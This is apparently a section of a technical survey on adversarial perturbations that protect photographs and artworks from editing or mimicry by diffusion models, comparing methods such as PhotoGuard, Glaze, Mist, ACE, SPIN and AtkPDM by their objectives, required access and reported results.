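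Salman and colleagues made 60 edits and compared each edit of a protected photograph with an edit of the original that used the same prompt and random seed. The PSNR between the two edits averaged 14.9 decibels. Random noise of the same size gave 19.2 decibels, so even harmless changes to the input alter the edit a good deal. The editor still followed the prompt. Given a prompt to put two men in a wedding, it drew two men in wedding suits, with visible defects. The attack remains a common baseline, and *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on newer editors built from transformers.

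### Why a target helps to spoil a reconstruction

The owner doesn't want a grey picture as such. Any bad edit would do, which makes the aim untargeted. To see why a targeted loss serves it, let Δ = E(x + δ) − E(x) be the shift that the perturbation causes in the latent, and let g = z_target − E(x) be the shift that would reach the target exactly. Then

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² = ‖g‖² − 2⟨Δ, g⟩ + ‖Δ‖².

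The first term is fixed, so the attack improves its objective by moving the latent along g until it reaches the grey latent. By the triangle inequality, ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖g‖ − ‖Δ − g‖. If the photograph's latent starts 100 units from the grey latent and the attack brings it within 40 units, it has moved at least 60 units.

The untargeted version drops the target and maximises ‖Δ‖², the squared distance from the clean latent. For a small perturbation, Δ is roughly J_E δ, where J_E is the encoder's Jacobian, so the loss is ‖J_E δ‖² and its gradient is

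2 J_Eᵀ J_E δ.

The attack starts from a random perturbation. Computing each gradient multiplies the current perturbation by J_Eᵀ J_E, which gives the most weight to the directions the encoder amplifies most. If the encoder stretches one direction tenfold and leaves another unchanged, the gradient weights the first 100 times as heavily as the second. Repeated steps therefore turn the perturbation towards the most amplified direction, although the ℓ∞ budget and the use of gradient signs affect the exact result.

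The two losses can lead to different perturbations. Suppose g = (10, 0), and the budget allows a latent shift of either (4, 0) or (0, 9). The untargeted attack produces (0, 9) because it is longer. The targeted attack produces (4, 0), which leaves a squared distance of 36 to the target, compared with 181 for (0, 9). The longer shift is better only if it damages the picture more, and it may just add texture. A target lets the owner choose a direction known to remove content.

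### The posterior-collapse attack

Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, used a target that contains no picture at all. "Posterior collapse" is a training failure of variational autoencoders, in which the encoder's mean μ_i and variance σ_i² for each latent number stop carrying information about the input. The attack tries to cause it for one photograph by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's output to a narrow Gaussian centred on zero:

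½ Σ [ (σ_i² + μ_i²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ_i²) ], with v = 10⁻⁸.

Because v is so small, the squared means dominate the sum, so the attack is close to PhotoGuard's encoder attack with a latent of zeros as the target. Guo and colleagues present it as an advantage that their attack needs access only to the encoder, which holds just 3.39% of the model's parameters, but PhotoGuard's encoder attack also needs only the encoder.

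They tested it on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. For the prompt "add some snow" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the LPIPS distance between edits of the protected and clean photographs was 0.620, compared with 0.573 for PhotoGuard and 0.510 for AdvDM. The new attack had the highest LPIPS for all five prompts. By FID, however, it caused the largest change for only one prompt and the smallest for three.

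Guo and colleagues also tried the reverse, maximising the divergence from a standard Gaussian, which pushes the latent away from zero. The snow edits then stayed closer to the original photograph, at an LPIPS distance of 0.54, compared with 0.69 when the attack pulled the latent towards zero. In one example no snow appeared, so pushing the latent away from zero can block an edit while leaving the photograph recognisable and destroying less of its content than pulling the latent towards zero.

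### Glaze and Mist

Someone who imitates a painter trains a model on the paintings, so the target can also determine what the model learns. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, use the same artwork in a different style. Glaze first repaints the picture, for example as a cubist work, and then solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_style)‖² over δ, subject to a perceptual distance of at most p.

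The perceptual distance is LPIPS, and its limit, p, is 0.05. Unlike an ℓ∞ budget, this limit doesn't cap the change to each pixel value, so the perturbation can be larger where people are less likely to notice it. A model trained on the result should associate the artist's name with the wrong style. The artist needs only a laptop and a public image encoder, such as Stable Diffusion's.

Shan and colleagues judged Glaze mainly by surveying artists, 1,156 in all. About 93% rated the protection successful, and 92% said the changes were too small to reduce the value of their art. When an artist had protected only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% still rated it successful. Anti-DreamBooth lost much more of its effect when clean photographs were mixed in, but the results are hard to compare because it was measured by a face-recognition score and Glaze by artists' opinions of a style. Glaze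 did less well in later tests that used purification.

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the encoder loss with AdvDM's denoising loss:

maximise w · (denoising loss) − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖.

The target y is a dense pattern made from the word "MIST", w is normally 10,000, and the attack runs for 100 steps with a budget of 17/255. The method needs both the encoder and the denoiser. Combining the losses is meant to cover both textual inversion, which keeps the denoiser fixed and so suits an attack on the denoising loss, and DreamBooth, which usually leaves the encoder unchanged. Liang and Wu tested each loss on paintings by Van Gogh.

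| Loss | Textual inversion, FID | Textual inversion, precision | DreamBooth, FID | DreamBooth, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 237.56 | 0.90 | 274.40 | 0.88 |
| Denoising only | 465.82 | 0.02 | 376.15 | 0.38 |
| Encoder only | 419.43 | 0.04 | 392.94 | 0.26 |
| Both, w = 10,000 | 371.12 | 0.22 | 444.92 | 0.10 |

The combination did best on DreamBooth but worst on textual inversion. A weight of 1,000 gave better protection on three of the four measures. The test used one painter and only 50 generated pictures per setting, so small differences between the rows mean little.

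The FID also depended on the target image. When Mist used only the encoder loss against DreamBooth, the FID was 325.58 with a black image, 392.93 with the MIST pattern and 497.54 with a photograph of a building. Liang and Wu still chose the pattern, because protection with repetitive targets better survived cropping and resizing of the paintings. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Mist's perturbations are easier to see than Glaze's, especially at high strength.

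### Teaching a model the same error every time

The successor to Mist is ACE, from *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, which Zheng, Liang and Wu published at the ICLR conference in 2025. It applies the target to the denoiser's output:

minimise over δ the average over t and n of ‖n_θ(z_t, t) − T‖²,

where z_t is the noisy latent of the protected image and T is the latent of a busy, high-contrast pattern. A good denoiser returns a different noise estimate for each draw, but ACE pushes it to return the same pattern for every protected image. A variant called ACE+ adds 100 · ‖E(x + δ) − T‖², the encoder loss with the same target. Both need the encoder and the denoiser.

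After LoRA customisation on portraits protected by ACE with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, software found no face in any of the generated pictures. The share without a detectable face was 33% for Anti-DreamBooth, 4% for AdvDM and 2% for PhotoGuard's encoder attack, the same as with no protection. ACE+ adds an encoder term to ACE, which changed SDEdit's output more but weakened the protection against LoRA, where only 7% of the pictures had no detectable face.

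People saw a much smaller difference. Zheng and colleagues showed 1,304 artists pairs of pictures from models trained on protected images and asked which was worse. A worse picture means the protection worked better, and the artists judged ACE's picture worse than Anti-DreamBooth's in just 55% of the examples.

Zheng and colleagues hypothesise that a model customised on protected images learns to cancel the error the perturbation causes. It would then apply the same correction to every picture it generates, where there is no error to cancel, so the pattern would appear in reverse. With a shared target, the corrections for different photographs would add up instead of conflicting. As evidence, they compared the original model's error on a protected image with the customised model's error on the clean one. The cosine similarity was −0.30, so the errors pointed in partly opposite directions.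 This is modest support by itself, but it fits the later experiments of Park and colleagues.

### Attacking the finished edit

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack treats the whole editor as one function f, from the photograph and prompt to the finished picture:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The target is again a grey image or random noise, with the same budget of 16/255. Because the loss measures the final picture, the attack can also counteract the prompt, as in the wedding example, where the suits disappeared. Across the 60 edits, PSNR fell from 14.9 decibels with the encoder attack to 13.6 with this one.

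To calculate the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the result, the computer has to work backwards through every denoising step, and it normally keeps every step's intermediate results in memory. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so they worked backwards through only a few steps, which gives an approximate gradient. Even with this shortcut, Zheng and colleagues found that the attack took 878 seconds and used 16.8 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 21 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes for the encoder attack. They ran the slower attack on a more powerful card, so the difference in time would be larger on the same card.

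The diffusion attack also has to assume a prompt. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both PhotoGuard attacks on InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions. With the instruction used to compute the perturbation, the diffusion attack did slightly more damage, with a PSNR of 13.2 decibels against 13.9 for the encoder attack. With five other instructions, the diffusion attack's PSNR rose to 16.8, while the encoder attack's rose only to 14.4. Since an owner rarely knows the instruction in advance, the encoder attack, which also takes less compute, may be the better choice.

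### DiffusionGuard and SPIN

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, cut the cost by attacking a single denoising step. They studied inpainting, in which a user marks a region to keep, such as a face, and the model redraws the rest. The model receives the marked region as extra input channels, without noise. An ordinary diffusion model starts with rough outlines, but Choi and colleagues saw that an inpainting model produces fine facial details at its very first step, because training has taught it to copy the kept region. They therefore solve

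maximise ‖n_θ(x_T, T, M, x + δ)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255,

where x_T is pure noise and M is the mask that marks the region. This makes the first noise estimate as large as possible, with no target image and no comparison with the true noise. Each iteration needs only one pass through the denoiser. The choice of this loss rests on experiments, in which it beat the losses of AdvDM and PhotoGuard on most measures.

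Only the part of the perturbation inside the mask reaches the model, and the owner can't know which mask someone will draw. DiffusionGuard therefore shrinks the outline of its own mask by random amounts during the attack. Choi and colleagues tested it on 42 images with five masks and ten prompts each. They used CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors, to score how well the change in the picture matched the change in the text. On masks the attack had not used, the score was 24.3 without protection, 23.3 with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and 21.8 with DiffusionGuard. DiffusionGuard took 11 seconds to reach a PSNR that took PhotoGuard 90 seconds.

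AdvDM's result in this test shows the danger of relying on PSNR. With AdvDM, the edits differed more from the clean edits than they did with PhotoGuard, at 13.4 decibels compared with 14.5. But they still matched the prompt, with a CLIP score of 24.27, almost the same as with no protection.

SPIN keeps the finished edit as its goal but estimates it early:

1. Edit the clean photograph once, and store the final latent as a reference.
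2. Start editing the protected photograph with the same instruction, and stop at an early step.
3. Add different noise to the current latent to make four versions.
4. Estimate the clean latent from each version in one step.
5. Adjust the perturbation to increase the average cosine distance between these estimates and the reference, then return to step 2.

For a model that predicts noise, the fourth step applies the earlier formula for x̂ to latents. Gu and colleagues also attacked an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. This model mixes a latent z with noise n as z_t = (1 − t)z + tn and learns to predict the velocity u = n − z, so the clean latent is z_t − tu. In both cases, the gradient skips the remaining denoising steps.

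With 20 iterations and a budget of 8/255, SPIN took 16 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3. On the same graphics card, PhotoGuard's encoder attack took 8.4 seconds and its diffusion attack 311. Two vision-language models judged whether each edit had failed, either by ignoring the instruction or by looking badly degraded. SPIN's success rate was 90% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix. With new instructions, it was 85% and 91%, while the best earlier methods, which did not include DiffusionGuard, reached 69% and 85%.

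Most of SPIN's strength comes from the one-step estimate. On Stable Diffusion 3, the PSNR was 20.8 decibels with random noise, 11.7 with one estimate and 11.2 with four. Using four estimates instead of one helped more with new instructions on InstructPix2Pix, where it lowered the PSNR from 15.5 to 14.1.

### Access, budgets and reported effects

| Method | What it optimises | Access needed | Budget | Reported effect |
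|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | Latent close to a grey image's | Encoder | 16/255 | PSNR between edits 14.9 dB; 19.2 with random noise |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | Finished edit close to a grey image | Whole editor | 16/255 | PSNR between edits 13.6 dB |
| Posterior collapse | Latent close to zero | Encoder | 16/255 | LPIPS between edits 0.62; 0.57 with PhotoGuard |
| Glaze | Latent close to the artwork's in another style | Encoder | LPIPS 0.05 | 93% of artists rated it successful |
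| Mist | High denoising loss, latent close to a pattern's | Encoder and denoiser | 17/255 | DreamBooth precision from 0.88 to 0.10 |
| ACE | Denoiser's output close to a fixed pattern | Encoder and denoiser | 4/255 | Pictures with no detectable face from 2% to 100% |
| DiffusionGuard | Large noise estimate at the first step | Encoder and denoiser | 16/255 | CLIP score from 24.3 to 21.8 on new masks |
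| SPIN | One-step estimates far from the clean edit | Encoder and denoiser | 8/255 | 85% and 91% of edits failed on new instructions |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the budgets differ fourfold and the methods protect against different uses. All eight methods need the weights of at least an encoder. But *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that companies offer most of the strongest editors only through an online interface, so the image's owner has to use a surrogate model. Salman and colleagues proposed that developers protect users' images themselves and train each new model to fail on images with perturbations already in circulation.

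## Which part of a diffusion model the perturbation breaks

When a perturbation spoils a latent diffusion model's edit, the part that fails may be the encoder, the denoiser or the decoder. PhotoGuard's encoder attack works without ever running the denoiser to compute the perturbation, so attacking the encoder alone can be enough. AdvDM maximises the denoiser's error, but its gradient also passes through the encoder, so it might succeed just by moving the latent a long way. In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran three tests to separate these possibilities.

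### Three tests of the encoder and the denoiser

Xue and colleagues first tested how far AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist move the latent. They put latents and pixels on a common scale, then divided the largest change to any latent value by the largest change to any pixel value. The latent change was up to about ten times the pixel change, so the encoder amplifies these perturbations. AdvDM is the informative case, because PhotoGuard and part of Mist's objective target the latent directly. The ratio depends on the latent value that changed most, which may not be typical. It also doesn't show whether the denoiser could have repaired the latent.

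The second test leaves out the denoiser. Xue and colleagues encoded a perturbed picture, decoded it straight away, and compared the result with an SDEdit edit of the same picture. Both showed distorted shapes and strong colours with AdvDM, and traces of the target pattern with Mist and PhotoGuard, so much of the visible damage was present before any denoising. But they compared the images by eye, and the paper's main examples use SDEdit strengths of 0.2 and 0.3. At these strengths SDEdit keeps much of its input, so a spoiled latent will usually give a similar-looking edit. The denoiser contributes more at higher strengths.

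The third test left out the encoder and applied projected gradient descent directly to the latent to raise the denoising loss. The budget was 0.5 on the normalised scale, nearly ten times the pixel budget, yet the denoiser's noise estimates remained reasonable. Even with much larger budgets, SDEdit returned pictures close to the decoded latents.

This is the most direct evidence that the denoiser is robust. However, it comes from a failed attack, and the history of defensive distillation shows how misleading that can be. The test also covers only a model with its original weights and only the denoising loss, which Park and colleagues later found to be a poor indicator of protection.

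*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* extends the test to customisation. It moved Anti-DreamBooth's alternating attack from pixels to latents, then customised Stable Diffusion directly on the perturbed latents. The decoded latents showed an unexpected change of style, which the customised model reproduced with little further damage. The experiment was small, but it suggests that Anti-DreamBooth also depends heavily on the encoder.

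### Leaving the denoiser out of the gradient

If the encoder accounts for most of the damage, an attack may not need the denoiser's slopes. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's loss for one draw of noise is

2√ᾱ_t · J_Eᵀ J_nᵀ (n_θ − n),

where J_E is the encoder's Jacobian and J_n is the Jacobian of the denoiser's output with respect to its noisy input. Multiplying by J_nᵀ is the expensive part, because it means working backwards through the denoiser.

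Xue and colleagues removed J_n from the product, treating it as the identity matrix. This shortcut, called score distillation, comes from research on generating 3D objects from text. The attack still runs the denoiser forwards to find its error, n_θ − n, but then uses that error as the gradient at the latent and backpropagates through the encoder alone. The time per image fell from about 65 seconds to 30, and the memory from about 16 gigabytes to 8. The edits were about as badly damaged as before. At the lowest of three SDEdit strengths, the FID was 242.5 with the shortcut and 251.8 without it. At the highest, it was 299.3 with the shortcut and 297.3 without it.

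This result is weaker evidence about the denoiser than it may seem. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the ideal denoiser's slope is √0.5, a positive constant. Dropping this factor makes the gradient larger but doesn't change its sign, and projected gradient descent uses only the sign. If a real denoiser's Jacobian acts roughly like a positive constant, removing it will barely weaken the attack, whether or not the denoiser is robust.

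### Lowering the loss also spoils edits

Xue and colleagues then reversed the direction of each step, so that the perturbation lowered the denoising loss. The edits came out blurred, even though a lower loss means more accurate noise estimates. The table gives results at the lowest SDEdit strength, and higher numbers mean more damage. The human scores come from a survey in which 53 people ranked the methods, with 5 points for first place and 1 for last.

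| Attack | FID | LPIPS | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 0.092 | 1.16 |
| AdvDM, raising the loss | 251.8 | 0.511 | 2.03 |
| AdvDM, lowering the loss | 199.5 | 0.604 | not tested |
| Score distillation, lowering the loss | 206.0 | 0.535 | 4.34 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 342.5 | 0.540 | 3.23 |

Lowering the loss did less damage than raising it by FID, but slightly more by LPIPS. People strongly preferred lowering the loss as protection and rated its protected pictures the most natural, at 4.55 compared with 2.94 for AdvDM. The perturbations followed edges already in the picture, which probably made them less distracting, although they were not much smaller by the usual measures. The protected pictures had an LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.425, compared with 0.437 for AdvDM.

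Edits also fail when the perturbation lowers the model's loss, which is a problem for the explanation behind AdvDM, that an edit fails because the perturbed image is improbable under the model. Lowering the loss lowers an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so it should usually make the image more probable, if anything. Low probability therefore can't be necessary for an edit to fail. A simpler explanation is that both attacks move the latent away from that of the original picture, and SDEdit starts from the moved latent. Raising the loss moves it towards latents that are hard to denoise, and lowering the loss moves it towards smooth ones that are easy to denoise.

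The low-probability account may explain attacks on customisation better. Xue and colleagues rated the attacks that only lowered the loss as the weakest against textual inversion, and those that raised it as among the strongest. Textual inversion minimises the denoising loss on its training pictures, so pictures with an unusually low loss may be easy to learn from.

Xue and colleagues suggest that the blur appears because lowering the loss pulls a picture towards the average of the training pictures. Their argument works best at noisy steps. Suppose the training set contains just two pictures, each a single number, −1 and 1. At a noisy step, where ᾱ = 0.01, their noisy versions centre on −0.1 and 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1. They overlap almost completely, so lowering the loss moves a picture towards the average, 0. At a nearly clean step, where ᾱ = 0.99, the noisy versions form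 two narrow, separate groups, and lowering the loss moves a picture towards the nearer training picture, which is sharp.

### Pixel-space models

A pixel-space diffusion model has no encoder, so attacking one tests the denoiser more directly. Xue and Chen perturbed pictures to maximise the denoising loss of three latent and three pixel-space models, then edited the pictures with SDEdit. The table shows the FID of the edits.

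| Model | Type | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixel-space | 186 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixel-space | 85 | 82 | 86 |

With a perturbation of 8/255, the FID roughly quadrupled for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but rose by only one point for Guided Diffusion, which works in pixel space. DiT, which uses a latent space like Stable Diffusion, was also vulnerable, even though its denoiser is a transformer and Stable Diffusion's is not. This suggests the latent space matters more than the denoiser's design. Xue and Chen also tried two other attacks on pixel-space models, the PhotoGuard attack that aims at the finished edit and the targeted attack ACE,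 and neither worked.

The clean scores differ partly because the models edited different test pictures. DiT and Guided Diffusion edited ImageNet photographs, and the others edited cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF also had an advantage because it receives a 64-pixel version of the picture as a guide, which the attack did not alter. Guided Diffusion had no such guide, so its result is better evidence. At 16/255, the SSIM of its edits fell a little, from 0.66 to 0.57, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

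Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the Gaussian noise that the model adds to its input. The perturbation is small compared with this noise, and the denoiser is trained to handle noise of every strength. At the step where ᾱ is one half, a perturbation of 8 pixel levels shrinks to less than 6. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the noise at that step has a standard deviation of about 90 levels. In a latent model, the encoder amplifies the perturbation before the model adds any noise. If the encoder amplifies it tenfold, most of the gap in size between the perturbation and the noise disappears.

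This explanation is incomplete, because random noise and a chosen perturbation add up differently over many pixels. A 256-pixel colour image has 196,608 values. If all of them shift by 5.7 levels, the ℓ2 length of the shift is about 2,500 levels. The noise has a standard deviation of 90 levels in any one fixed direction, so the shift is about 28 times the typical noise along the direction of the perturbation. A network sensitive to that direction could easily detect the shift, so the denoiser's robustness must also come from what it has learned to ignore. Training on noisy images alone may not be enough to teach this, since it did little to make Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier robust.

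The denoiser's task may also make it less sensitive to perturbations. In the one-dimensional example at ᾱ = 0.5, moving the image by 0.03 moves the ideal denoiser's estimate of the clean image by only 0.015. With Gaussian data, the ideal estimate never moves further than the image does, in any direction. Real images aren't Gaussian, and an estimate can change quickly when a noisy picture is consistent with two different scenes. Still, a good denoiser has less need to amplify small changes than a classifier, which has to choose between distinct labels.

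### Attacking the denoiser's internal features

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) replied in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, an AAAI conference paper, that earlier attacks had failed because they targeted the wrong quantity. Many denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink their internal picture in stages and then enlarge it again, with shortcuts that carry detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. The paper's attack, AtkPDM, pushes apart the features of the clean and perturbed images in the middle of the network, where the internal picture is smallest.

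Measurements in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization* suggest why this could succeed where raising the denoising loss fails. When an attack raised the loss of a pixel-space model, the features of clean and perturbed images barely differed in the shrinking and middle blocks. They diverged partway through the enlarging blocks but converged again by the output, perhaps because the shortcuts supplied detail that was less disturbed.

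AtkPDM measures the distance between features with the same formula as FID. The fuller version, AtkPDM+, changes the picture through a separate autoencoder, the one from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Encode the photograph, and keep the latent as the thing to be adjusted.
2. Decode the latent, and add noise to both the result and the original photograph.
3. Run both through the denoiser, and adjust the latent to push their middle features apart.
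4. If the decoded picture has changed too much, adjust the latent to bring it back towards the original.
5. Repeat from step 2, and publish the final decoded picture.

The 2024 version of *Pixel Is Not A Barrier* tested the attack on three pixel-space models, trained on churches, cats and faces, with 30 images for each. The table gives two LPIPS distances for each model, one between the protected and original photographs, which should be low for a good attack, and one between their SDEdit edits, which should be high.

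| Attack | Churches, photo | Churches, edit | Cats, photo | Cats, edit | Faces, photo | Faces, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the denoising loss | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The first row strongly supports Xue and Chen's finding. Raising the denoising loss badly damaged the photographs, yet the model edited them almost as if they were clean. AtkPDM+ changed the photographs much less but changed the edits more.

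Most of the gain seems to come from attacking the features instead of the denoising loss. On photographs of churches, *Pixel Is Not A Barrier* also attacked the loss, using the same autoencoder and the same limit on visible change. The photographs again changed by 0.13, but the edits changed by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 when the features were attacked. A pixel-space denoiser can therefore be much more vulnerable than attacks on its loss suggest.

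However, AtkPDM doesn't keep to the pixel budget that Xue and Chen used. It limits the distance between the two photographs' features in a pretrained classifier, but doesn't cap the change to each pixel value at 8/255 or 16/255. The autoencoder makes such a cap hard to meet, because an eightfold autoencoder typically changes pixel values by about 16 levels even without an attack. These changes can be hard to see if they follow the picture's structure, so the attack may still be useful to a photograph's owner.

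The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Xue and Chen found that existing attacks fail within a small pixel budget. Shih and colleagues accept that pixel-space models can resist pixel-level attacks, but found them vulnerable to what they call perceptual-level perturbations. An attack on the same features that limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 would settle whether the denoiser is robust within the smaller budget. If it failed, AtkPDM's freedom to make larger changes would explain its success, but if it worked, the earlier attacks were too weak.

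### Attacking DDIM inversion

DDIM inversion is a more literal test of reconstruction than SDEdit, because regenerating a photograph from its inverted noise should return the same photograph.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, argued that AdvDM suits this process poorly, because it attacks one random noise level at a time. An inversion passes through a chain of steps in which each error affects the next. Write I for the inversion, from photograph to noise latent, and G for the way back. DIA comes in two versions:

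- DIA-PT maximises ‖I(x + δ) − E(x + δ)‖², the distance the latent travels during inversion.
- DIA-R maximises ‖G(I(x + δ)) − (x + δ)‖², the reconstruction error after the full round trip.

DIA-R is close to the untargeted attack on an autoencoder, except that it compares the reconstruction with the perturbed photograph instead of the original. Since the two photographs are nearly the same, this makes little difference once the reconstruction error is large.

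Both versions need the gradient through the whole chain, the calculation that exhausted memory in PhotoGuard's attack on the finished edit. Hong and colleagues save memory by storing only the latent at each step, then working backwards one step at a time and recalculating intermediate results as needed. They also keep the chain short, with ten steps in each direction, and run 20 iterations of projected gradient descent.

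Hong and colleagues tested nine combinations of an inversion method and an editing method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels). The images came from PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images with editing instructions. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the edit and its prompt for two of these combinations. It also gives the PSNR of the background, which the edit should leave alone, averaged over all nine. Lower numbers mean a more effective attack. PID is another attack on the encoder.

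| Attack | CLIP, plain DDIM | CLIP, null-text inversion | Background PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| PhotoGuard | 24.6 | 24.0 | 19.7 |
| AdvDM | 24.5 | 23.7 | 19.6 |
| PID | 21.2 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| DIA-PT | 23.5 | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| DIA-R | 23.5 | 22.3 | 16.3 |

DIA-R damaged the background most on average, lowering its PSNR by 8.1 decibels, compared with 4.8 for AdvDM. But with plain DDIM, the most direct form of reconstruction, PID lowered the CLIP score more, although it attacks only the encoder. With most of the other combinations, PID had much less effect and DIA was clearly stronger. For two of the nine combinations, no attack lowered the CLIP score by more than about 0.1. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the editing methods, which lost much of the original content even from clean photographs.

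These results show that attacking the whole chain helps, but they don't show that the denoiser is the weak part, because DIA's gradient, like AdvDM's, finally passes through the encoder. An attack on the same chain that perturbed the latent directly would be a better test.

The damage also depends partly on the sampler's settings. Hong and colleagues repeated the test on 140 of the images with 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 sampling steps. The attacks became weaker as the number of steps rose, although DIA still had an effect at 1,000. They suggest that smaller steps give more chances to correct an error. Another reason is that inversion becomes more accurate. With infinitely many steps, the same prompt in both directions and no guidance, sampling would exactly reverse inversion. The model would then return whatever latent it had received, perturbed or not, as a flow model does, and the only remaining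 error would come from the autoencoder.

### Why perturbed images reconstruct badly

In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well DDIM inversion reconstructs images with different kinds of perturbation, looking for a signal that purification could use.

| Perturbation | Main target | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
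| None | None | 0.004 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Denoiser | 0.034 |
| Mist | Encoder and denoiser | 0.056 |
| PID | Encoder | 0.669 |

All three attacks raised the error, and PID raised it to about 20 times the level that Anti-DreamBooth did. This is further evidence that attacking the encoder is the easiest way to disrupt reconstruction in a latent model.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbed images must reconstruct badly. It runs as follows:

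1. Assume that the denoiser's noise estimates for the clean and perturbed images differ by at least Q, a clearly visible amount.
2. Inversion builds the final noise latent from these estimates, so the two noise latents also differ by about Q.
3. Because DDIM is reversible, the perturbed image's noise latent must also be that of some ordinary image x′, and the reconstruction will look like x′.
4. Near the end of inversion, large differences between images produce only small differences between noise latents. For the noise latents to differ by Q, x′ must therefore be very far from the clean image.

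The first step assumes much of what the proof is meant to explain. A perturbation can spoil an edit by moving the latent, even if the denoiser handles the moved latent correctly. The third step causes a more serious problem. If inversion were exactly reversible, the noise latent of the perturbed image would lead back to that image. Then x′ would be x + δ, which is close to x, and the reconstruction error would be zero. The proof therefore relies on reversibility to identify x′, even though its conclusion can hold only if inversion is not exactly reversible.

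A more likely explanation is the approximation in DDIM inversion, which works well only when the noise estimates change slowly from one noise level to the next. A perturbed latent may lie where they change faster, so the denoising path drifts further from the inversion path. DIA-R searches for such perturbations directly, and the weaker effect at higher step counts fits this explanation.

For PID, however, the diffusion process may contribute little to the error. The reconstruction also passes through the encoder and decoder, and a perturbation that moves the latent far enough will spoil the picture even without inversion. Measuring the error of D(E(x + δ)) would show how much of the 0.669 comes from the autoencoder alone.

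## Editors that read the source image through attention

Many recent editors start from pure noise and use the source photograph only as a reference. Attention carries details from the photograph into the new picture at every step, so an attack can target the attention itself.

### How FLUX.1 Kontext uses the source image

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor of this kind from Black Forest Labs. It is a latent diffusion model whose denoiser is a transformer, a network that works on tokens, which are lists of numbers. For a 512 × 512 pixel photograph, the encoder produces a 64 × 64 grid with 16 numbers at each position. The model packs each 2 × 2 block of positions into one token, which gives 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels.

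The transformer receives 512 text tokens, including padding, 1,024 tokens for the picture being generated, and 1,024 reference tokens for the source photograph. In each attention layer, every output token q compares itself with every token k. The comparison gives a score s_qk, which becomes a weight:

A_qk = exp(s_qk) / Σ_j exp(s_qj).

The output token then takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Its weights add up to one, so

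text share + output share + reference share = 1.

Suppose the attention shares are 0.2 for text, 0.5 for the output and 0.3 for the reference. If a perturbation removes the reference share and leaves the other scores alone, the text share rises to 0.29 and the output share to 0.71. If it raises the reference share to 0.9, only 0.1 is left for text and output combined. The shares vary between layers. Kontext has 19 double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and images, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both.

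### Raising the flow-matching error

Kontext uses flow matching, like the Stable Diffusion 3 editor that SPIN attacked, so it estimates a velocity instead of the noise. The counterpart of AdvDM's attack is

maximise over δ the average over p, t and n of ‖v_θ(z_t, t, p, E(x + δ)) − (n − z_p)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here v_θ is the model's velocity estimate, p is an instruction, z_p is the latent of the edit that the model makes from the clean photograph, and z_t is z_p mixed with noise n at level t. The one-step estimate of the finished edit, z_t − t · v_θ, has a squared error equal to t² times the flow-matching error. The attack therefore pushes the predicted edit away from the edit made from the clean photograph, whereas AdvDM raises the error in recovering the protected picture.

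Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, found that this attack made Kontext's output slightly blurry and oddly lit but left the face recognisable. On CelebA-HQ portraits, identity similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.68, probably because changing a whole picture's lighting produces a large squared error without hiding the face.

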